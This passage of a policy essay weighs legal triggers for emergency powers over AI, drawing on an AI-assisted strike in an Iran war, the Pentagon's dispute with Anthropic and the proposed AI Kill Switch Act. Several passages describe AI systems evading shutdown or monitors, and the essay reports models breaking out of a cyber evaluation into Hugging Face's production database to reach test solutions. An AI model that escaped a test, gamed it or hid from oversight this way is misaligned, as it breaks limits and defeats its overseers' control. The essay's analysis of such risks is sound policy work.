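The laws of war treat buildings differently from people. An army may attack an object that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs a targeting system could meet that test while its technicians remain civilians, although the attacker would have to weigh the harm to them and to others who depend on the same machines, such as hospital patients. This is a problem for a participation trigger, because a public register of the AI systems taking part in a war would help courts and legislators but also give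 the enemy a list of possible targets.

### AI in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the US and Israel attacked Iran. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned the strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources and helps commanders choose and coordinate attacks. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Maven used Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft legal justifications for strikes. This reported use of Claude is very close to that of the imaginary company's model.

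That day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 deaths. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by about 2017, and that it had a football pitch and playground markings by 2018.

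The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so much of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials who worked on it. They described several failures. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered into Maven as a military facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time for checking, and Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to flag outdated information, though it isn't clear why.

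The Pentagon also had few people left to catch the mistake. Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. A single reviewer who spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would need 500 hours, or about three weeks of nonstop work. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

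People disagree about how much of this to blame on AI. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data that goes into Maven and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame because they had supplied the outdated data. This is consistent with the investigators' complaint that staff relied too heavily on AI, since some people got the record wrong and others trusted a machine to catch the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting shows an AI system independently deciding to attack the school, and the head of Central Command says people keep the final say over targets. No one has publicly established what, if anything, Claude did with this site.

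Legal responsibility is also disputed. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

The US war with Iran mostly supports using participation in conflict as a trigger. The war was public knowledge without the Pentagon's report, and journalists learned within weeks that AI was helping to choose targets. But the details needed for governing the AI, such as what the system recommended and who checked it, are still mostly secret. A law that gave investigators access to records of these details once fighting began would be more useful than one that only recognised the fighting.

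### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude began months before the war, so the war did not cause it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, includes the dispute's early stages among the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that restricted its use. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new military platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

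Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. The Pentagon saw this as a supplier trying to control military decisions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every AI services contract. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of the company's technology in one operation. Emil Michael, a senior official, later treated this as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

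Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

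The Defense Production Act is a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes its two main compulsory powers. The first lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders, and the government uses it regularly. The second lets the government allocate goods and services on conditions it chooses and force companies to accept contracts, but it has barely used this power since the Korean War.

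Whether the second power would have worked depends on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that only the terms of sale were changing. Anthropic could reply that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, and the regulations generally let companies reject orders for things they don't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's breadth slightly favours the government on this point. An order to retrain Claude to remove limits from the model itself would look much more like a demand for a new product, and might raise free-speech questions. He also notes that a threat can change a company's behaviour even if the dispute never reaches court.

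Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Soon afterward OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, which it said included all of Anthropic's safety terms and more. But Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI could enforce those terms only by walking away, which Anthropic had also thought it was free to do.

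The attack on Iran began the following day, and the Pentagon kept using Claude. People familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude helped with intelligence and with operations against Iran until about the end of September, a month after Hegseth's deadline. Claude was difficult to remove because it was deeply embedded in Maven. On 5 October an official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

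The government had described the same company as a possible saboteur and as a supplier it might have to conscript, and then used its product in a war. The concern may still have been sincere, since an army can depend on a supplier and distrust it, and dependence may even be a reason for distrust. But the episode shows how easily a threat label can change with the bargaining, and a war is a much firmer fact than such a label.

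### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. One covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation under that law in March and that the government appealed. In her full judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had denied it a fair process and had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with it.

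Much of her reasoning concerned evidence. The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, dated after the two public announcements, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not access it, change it, shut it down or see what users asked it. The government then argued instead that the real danger was a corrupted update. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

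The second statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation, and that Anthropic's motives didn't matter. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of the company's public statements. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that this reading would let the government apply the designation to any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

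The AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, makes a serious argument for the majority's view: a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. A commander has a real problem if the software won't carry out a task in the middle of a battle, however good the supplier's reasons. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier but objected to the punishment that came with the choice.

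For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's judgment still protects Anthropic from the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

A conflict trigger would have protected Anthropic from all this only briefly. On 27 February the US was not yet at war with Iran, so Hegseth could not have used a law that required such a war. By the next day he could have. He would not have needed to show that Anthropic was dangerous, and his new powers might have let him take an unrestricted Claude. Requiring a war stops a government from inventing a threat to justify emergency powers, but once the war starts, the government may have to prove far less about the company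 it targets.

### What war does to restraint

A government at war may want fewer restrictions on AI, even though people usually think of emergency governance as a way to restrict dangerous AI. It needs targets quickly and fears that the enemy will move faster. In the Iran campaign, the demand for speed was one reason staff relied on Maven. A conflict trigger attached to a general power to "control" AI could therefore make AI less safe when its mistakes kill the most people.

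Judges may also be more reluctant to intervene during a conflict. In April, months before its final ruling, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, although it hadn't yet decided whether the designation was lawful. Its *Order* (2026) weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict". The war was one reason the company had to bear that risk while the case continued.

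A government can also loosen its limits in peacetime, and a conflict trigger would not stop it. Hegseth demanded unrestricted use of AI and cut the civilian-harm teams before the US began fighting Iran.

The conflict trigger also misses most of the dangers that worry the minister who read the Zero Energy result. States constantly break into one another's networks to steal information, and this spying does not start an armed conflict. Lawyers generally accept that a cyberattack could start one if it killed people or wrecked equipment as a bombing would. They disagree about attacks that only erase data or shut down services. A state could use a model like Astra to copy files from every ministry in London, and a government with only a conflict trigger could not respond with emergency measures.

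Accidents fit this trigger even less well. If a model escaped its developer's control and began disabling power stations, the incident might not involve a state using force or an organised armed group, in which case it would not legally be an armed conflict. The law of war requires at least two parties, and existing definitions do not count an AI acting on its own as a party, however capable it is. If a legislature stretched the definitions to include it, the trigger would lose its main advantage, which is that courts already know what it means.

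### Switching on duties

Supporters of a conflict trigger have a good reply to the worry that it would loosen the rules. The law of war permits soldiers to do things that would otherwise be crimes, but it imposes duties on them at the same time. They must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions before attacking and call off an attack when they learn that the target is civilian. An emergency law for AI could likewise, when fighting breaks out, impose extra obligations on anyone using AI to choose targets, whether or not it also granted extra powers.

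The Minab strike suggests what some of these obligations might be. Before an attack, someone could be required to check how old the information about the site is and search other databases for contrary evidence. A civilian-harm specialist could be required to review targets near homes and schools, which was routine in recent years but never mandatory. The system could record what it recommended and why. After a serious error, the military could be required to stop using the relevant function until someone had found and fixed the cause, much as aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

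The rules that the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over would not have filled this gap. They concerned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. By the military's account, people made the final decisions in Iran. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a person to approve each target. An officer who hurriedly approves hundreds of machine-ranked targets may satisfy the wording without exercising much judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had passed no law on the military's use of AI models or their reliability as of April 2026.

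Duties that begin only when fighting starts would come too late for attacks on the first day. The planners had put the Minab site on their target list before the war, and no peacetime legislature would have known that there was anything to review. The law of war addresses this problem by placing its duty of precaution on those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out. An AI law could do the same by covering any target list, even if the attack never takes place.

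A participation trigger would also need someone to enforce it. Courts tend to defer during wars, and the company that made the model may be unable to see how the army uses it, as Anthropic was. An inspector with security clearance and access to the system's records would have a better chance of enforcing it, particularly if the inspector reported to the legislature rather than the defence secretary. The duties it triggers could begin automatically when planning for an attack begins, while any power to seize a company's model or override its safeguards would need a separate vote and would expire unless legislators renewed it.

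## The case for acting on measured capabilities and incidents

Parliament could instead tie certain emergency powers to a measured result, such as a model breaking into a hardened network, unaided, in at least half of its test runs. GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in every run, would be well above that threshold, and the minister would not need to convince anyone that the country was in danger. If Astra had fallen short of the threshold, the minister could not have used those powers, however worried the public was.

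A threshold like this also gives developers some protection. The legislators who set it don't know which company will reach it first, so they are less able to favour a friend or punish a critic. Favouritism is a real danger when officials have more discretion. When President Trump gave officials a say in who gets early access to frontier models, the Cato Institute analyst Juan Londoño warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

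Governments have published such thresholds before for technologies with both civilian and military uses. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that for decades US export rules set public thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption. Companies could look up their obligations even though the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy wants AI developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model.

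Deciding in advance which test results count as dangerous should also reduce delay. A government that waits until a result arrives will have to decide while the company, its customers and its investors argue their case. If it set the threshold a year earlier, most of those arguments will already be over. Officials may still fail to follow the rule, as pilots do when they continue most unstable landings, but they will find it harder to pretend that the rule was unclear.

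### If-then commitments

AI companies have already written rules of this kind for themselves. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to provide them. Karnofsky (2024) calls X a tripwire in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks along these lines, though they explained little about how they chose their tripwires.

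Karnofsky proposed some tests for a good tripwire capability. There must be a plausible way for the capability to cause enormous harm. As a guide, he suggests a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The protections should also be difficult to provide, because the developer should adopt easy ones straight away rather than wait for a tripwire. The capability should be one that could arrive fairly soon, and its description should be clear enough for someone to design a test.

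Designing the test is hard. In 2024 most company tests were easy, such as asking a model questions about biological weapons. A model that did badly was clearly far from dangerous, but one that did well might still be unable to guide an amateur through making a weapon. Karnofsky therefore suggested "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task of equal difficulty.

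Such a test would be slow and expensive, so developers would mostly use cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires. A model that fails one of these should also fail the limit eval. If a model passes the limit eval, it may still be harmless in practice, but no further test could show that, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume the danger is real and act.

Zero Energy comes close to a limit eval for hacking. OpenAI's response to Astra's abilities shows that an if-then commitment depends heavily on its "then" half. The company released the model, with safeguards, even though it could not rule out that the model had reached its own "Critical" level. OpenAI had chosen the threshold, interpreted the evidence and decided what response was required. A statute could give at least some of those tasks to someone else.

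### Thresholds that name a user

Many capability thresholds already depend on who is using the model. Three of Karnofsky's six tripwires specify a user. One is the ability to help a nonexpert produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The other two are the ability to help a "moderately resourced" state programme deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind and the ability to greatly strengthen such a programme's cyber operations. His tripwires for persuasion, for finding or exploiting software flaws and for automating AI research don't specify a user.

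The company frameworks that Karnofsky quotes made similar distinctions. Google's criterion was whether a model could help a "non-expert" develop known biological threats. OpenAI's framework distinguished between an expert inventing a new kind of threat and someone with basic training making a weapon, and Anthropic expected the risk to rise first from non-state attackers. The versions that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 still treated help for novices differently from help for experts or state programmes.

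Testers in these cases try to measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a user's chance of success. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 11%, and a state laboratory's from 70% to 75%. The uplift is ten percentage points for the novice and five for the laboratory. If a rule restricted any model with an uplift above eight points, the novice's result would trigger it but the laboratory's would not, even though the laboratory is far more likely to succeed.

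A measured threshold is therefore less neutral than it looks, because whoever wrote it decided which users to worry about. But it is defined by a type of user rather than a country, so testers can recruit volunteers with the right amount of training and don't have to guess what a rival government intends. State programmes are harder to imitate because few testers have access to a weapons laboratory.

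### The AI Kill Switch Act

Incident triggers avoid some of these difficulties because they depend on something that has happened. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill built around such a trigger, would let the secretary of homeland security order an AI company to restrict or shut down a system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July.

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would not cover a company that keeps its only frontier model for internal use, or one that publishes its model's weights and earns little from them.

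Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Four kinds of event qualify, as long as they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
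- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission

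Only the item about unintended conduct requires deaths or damage. Concealment, sabotage and loss of control can all happen before anyone is hurt, so the bill is less reactive than that requirement suggests. It is also very broad. For example, a customer-service agent that keeps granting refunds against its instructions has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out shutting down a frontier model in such a case.

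Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The company must then carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and warn users where it can. Officials check that it has complied and report to Congress. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which over 25 days could equal what the smallest covered company earned from its model in a year.

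The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails automatically. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

Because of court review, this trigger depends less on the government's own judgment than most threat triggers do, although the bill doesn't set a standard of proof for the secretary's finding. The bill is weakest on how an emergency ends, because it doesn't give orders an expiry date or specify what the company must show to have one lifted. By contrast, the airlines that had to ground their 737 MAX aircraft learned which corrections would let the planes fly again.

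### An enemy, an unused ability and a test that escaped

Suppose an enemy state uses an American model to attack power stations, killing 30 people. The secretary's power to respond under the AI Kill Switch Act would depend partly on how the attackers got the model. If they opened an ordinary account, they would be users and the company running the service would be the operator, though the bill mentions users and operators separately without defining either. The secretary could then probably order the company to cut the attackers off, because it did not intend the attack and more than ten people died.

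If an enemy stole the weights and ran the model on its own computers, the enemy would have a good claim to be the operator, and it would have intended every part of the attack. A court would have to decide whether conduct is "unintended by a developer or operator" when only the developer objected to it. The answer might make little practical difference, because the developer couldn't switch off the stolen copy.

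Spying is harder still to fit into the bill. If it killed nobody and did less than $100 million of damage, the secretary would probably have to call it a loss of control, even though the model did exactly what its user asked. The bill also has no military exemption, so a strike by a friendly army, like the one on Minab, could in theory count if investigators found that an AI system's mistake had caused it. But officers chose the targets in Iran, and a homeland security secretary is unlikely to switch off the Pentagon's software during a war.

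The answer is much clearer for the minister's actual problem, a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused. An American secretary could not use Zero Energy as grounds for an order, because it was a structured test and no covered incident had happened.

Some supporters have described the bill as though it went further. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents it as a response to, among other things, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the same release, Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a power to act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill only in a part about the technical controls that the secretary should consider requiring. The government could therefore make a company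 install controls because of a risk, but could order the company to use them only after an incident.

A rival bill, the Frontier Act, would fill this gap. The bill, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four cosponsors, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This could allow the government to act on a capability before anyone misused it. But it would also restore much of the discretion of a threat trigger, because someone has to decide what is imminent.

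The third case really happened. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the models combined flaws in OpenAI's research systems with flaws at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to reach the test's solutions in Hugging Face's production database. The sponsors cite this breach as a reason for their bill, but it isn't clear that the bill would cover it.

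OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing, since it began in an evaluation that prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's live systems. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI could say that such testing does not require a controlled environment.

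It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the covered systems are those offered to third parties, which would exclude this model. The text may be slightly broader, because outside access is part of the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing. The government might argue that OpenAI was covered because of its public models and was therefore responsible for its private ones.

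The timing may explain the poor fit, since the copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. A short amendment could fix the problem by ending the testing exclusion once a system reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part. The same definition of an incident applies to both shutdown orders and the reporting duty, so under the narrow reading a company would not even have to tell the government about such a breach.

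The bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat in the next Congress, wants the House to pass it before the current one ends in early January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control the next Congress and may find some Republican support for AI rules, but that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

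### California's earlier trigger

States might act before Congress does. California already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its law counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. The death threshold is five times the federal bill's, and the damage threshold is ten times. The reporting rule covers only events involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so campaigners want a lower threshold that would include events like the summer's hacking, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

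In November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed stronger powers for the state. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state could order a halt if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, so it could act before anyone died.

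Deciding what counts as "compelling evidence" still takes judgment, but the plan includes checks on that judgment. State-licensed independent testers would give regulators their full findings, so officials would not have to rely on the company's word. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate. According to CalMatters, the power is meant for cases in which companies refuse to contain the system themselves.

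The proposal also has a practical limit, because models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Its own report concedes this, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The proposal is not yet law. California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them quickly. Congress could still obstruct it, since the Frontier Act as introduced would stop states from adding new obligations on audits and incident reports. However, Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws.

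### A secret line in Washington

The federal government has a capability threshold, but it is not public. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

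The order creates no power to stop a release and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Nor has it kept the government to that voluntary process. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts how the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models ten days after the signing. Even a published threshold limits favouritism only if officials can't bypass it.

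The order, the California proposal and the federal bill differ on nearly every part of an emergency power:

| | What sets it off | Who decides | What can follow | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland security secretary | A proportionate order, up to shutdown | Not specified |
| California proposal | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | State officials | The least restrictive sufficient measure, up to shutdown | When the imminent danger has passed |
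| Executive Order 14409 | A model reaches a classified cyber benchmark | NSA director | Voluntary early access for the government | After at most 30 days |

Keeping a threshold secret removes much of its advantage. Developers can't predict whether their models will cross it, and outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has treated two companies alike. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the completed framework remains classified and exempts open-source models. That exemption is strange for a security rule, since open models are the hardest for a government to recall. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration still had not released the framework in mid-October.

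There is a decent argument for keeping some details of the testing secret. A company that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fall just short on them, and detailed results might help attackers. De Mooy proposes publishing the categories of ability that matter, the standard of evidence and the decision process, while keeping the technical findings classified. Under her proposal, a review would end in the model's release unless the government invoked a specific legal power, and developers would receive written reasons and could appeal.

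China has been preparing for AI emergencies too. Its National Emergency Response Plan, which the State Council revised in 2025, names AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for. The same year, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, proposed a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. An emergency law could require more tests when a system crosses a yellow line and a halt when it crosses a red one.

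A proposed amendment in the UK would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. This could stop a copy of an AI model that its developer no longer controlled, provided the copy was running in the UK. It would also cut off every other service running in those data centres, which might include access to a hospital's records.

### When the measurement fails

Tests can miss an ability that a model has. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network on 5% of attempts. If testers run it 12 times, there is a 54% chance that they will see only failures. A criminal who tried 100 such networks at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, would spend about $17,000 and have a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one. (This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the first 50.)

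The obvious remedy is to run more tests. After 12 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. At $168 a run, this would cost roughly $50,000, far less than the $100 million of computing that brings a model under the AI Kill Switch Act.

Repeating an evaluation won't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test, or if users later give it better tools. Karnofsky accepts that a gap always remains between performance in a controlled test and danger in the real world. But a government that relies on perceived threat faces the same gap, because its officials will mostly be reading the same evaluations and adding their own guesses.

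Incident triggers can come too late, and slow reporting makes this worse. The federal bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, long enough for 23 consecutive Astra runs of median length. California's proposed 48-hour limit would leave time for three. Counting near misses helps, and the Hugging Face breach was a useful warning. But even a near miss has to happen before it can be counted, so a government worried about permanent harm also needs a capability threshold.

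Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Earlier US proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy objects that developers can structure their computing to stay under a threshold, that better algorithms achieve more with less computing, and that further training can add abilities cheaply. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations in a little over three years. The bill's $100 million threshold has the same problem. If training costs halved every year, a model that cost $400 million today would cost $100 million in two years, and later models of the same ability would fall outside the law just as more companies could afford to build them.

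The bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. This keeps them current but returns some discretion to the government, since the secretary could write them to target one company. Applying each change only to future models would prevent that, but would also exempt a dangerous model already on sale. Under De Mooy's more workable approach, regulators would use computing power as an easy first check for deciding which models to test, and would test again after any major change. An outdated threshold would then cause some unnecessary tests or miss some smaller models, but it would not by itself shut anything down.

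## Whether a capability's threat depends on who holds it

Governments usually consider the holder when they judge how dangerous a capability is. The holder is whoever controls or can use the capability, which could be a state, a company, a criminal group or, after an open release, anyone. Computing thresholds and network tests don't account for the holder. A threshold applies equally to every model above it, and GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same score on a network test whether its next user defends a hospital's computers or wants to lock the hospital's files for ransom.

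Before a legislature writes an emergency power, it has to decide how much a capability's threat depends on who holds it. If the threat depends mostly on the holder, a law that restricts a model for everybody will mostly burden harmless people, and officials need a power to restrict particular users. If the holder matters little, the law can rely on a measurement of the capability, which outsiders can check more easily than a judgment about somebody's motives.

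### Capability multiplied by intent

The American political scientist J. David Singer put the case for looking at the holder in its simplest form in *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958). He proposed that governments perceive threats roughly like this:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

The formula multiplies capability by intent, so a state poses no threat if it lacks either the ability or the wish to do harm. The government that feels threatened estimates both, and it can be wrong about either. Singer also saw that the two are hard to separate. In an arms race, each side infers hostile intent from the other's weapons, so it counts the weapons twice.

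In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), a study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979, Stephen Walt argued that states usually join forces against the most threatening state, which may not be the strongest. How threatening a state is depends on its overall power, how near it is, its capacity for attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. This helps explain why Western Europe sided with the US after 1945. The US was stronger than the Soviet Union, but it was an ocean away and seemed much less likely to invade.

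Two of Walt's factors apply poorly to software. Distance hardly slows a cyberattack, as WannaCry showed. The capacity for attack is also hard to separate from the capacity for defence, because a model that finds flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for intruders to exploit. A government that applied Walt's list to AI would probably end up relying on the other factors, overall power and intentions.

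In the best-known example, from *Constructing International Politics* (1995), Alexander Wendt wrote that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the US less than five North Korean ones do, because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not. Under Singer's formula, this is true only if Americans think North Korea is more than 100 times as likely as Britain to use its weapons. They may well think so, or they may not believe that threat rises in proportion to the number of weapons, since five could already destroy five cities.

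Wendt's own explanation relies on relationships rather than probabilities. He thinks that states become friends or enemies through long dealings with each other, and that what a weapon means to a state depends on its relationship with the holder. American planners, for example, do not worry that Britain will bomb Boston. If that is right, a government could draw up a fairly stable list of trusted holders for dangerous AI and concentrate on everyone else.

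### Hidden motives, stolen copies and accidents

The international relations scholar Robert Jervis distinguished the harm an actor can inflict from the perceived probability that it will do so. In *Deterrence and Perception*, he observed that the first is generally easier to judge. AI widens this difference because testers can measure how often a model breaks into a network by running it repeatedly, but they have no comparable test for how likely a foreign government is to attack.

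Intentions also change. In the 1970s the US sold F-14 fighters to Iran, whose shah was an ally. After the 1979 revolution the same aircraft belonged to a government that was holding American diplomats hostage. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states can never be certain of one another's present or future intentions, so they have to worry about what others are able to do.

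This objection is somewhat weaker for AI than for fighter planes. An F-14 stays dangerous for decades, but open models are only months behind the frontier, so a government that shares a model with an ally needs the ally's goodwill to last only until everyone else has something similar.

Copying is a more serious problem, because someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, whereas a stolen warhead goes missing. A competitor may not even need the weights. It can instead use distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities this way, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Safeguards meant to keep dangerous abilities from the wrong users can also fail. The UK government's *Inaugural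 report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledged that testers could bypass the protections on every system they tried.

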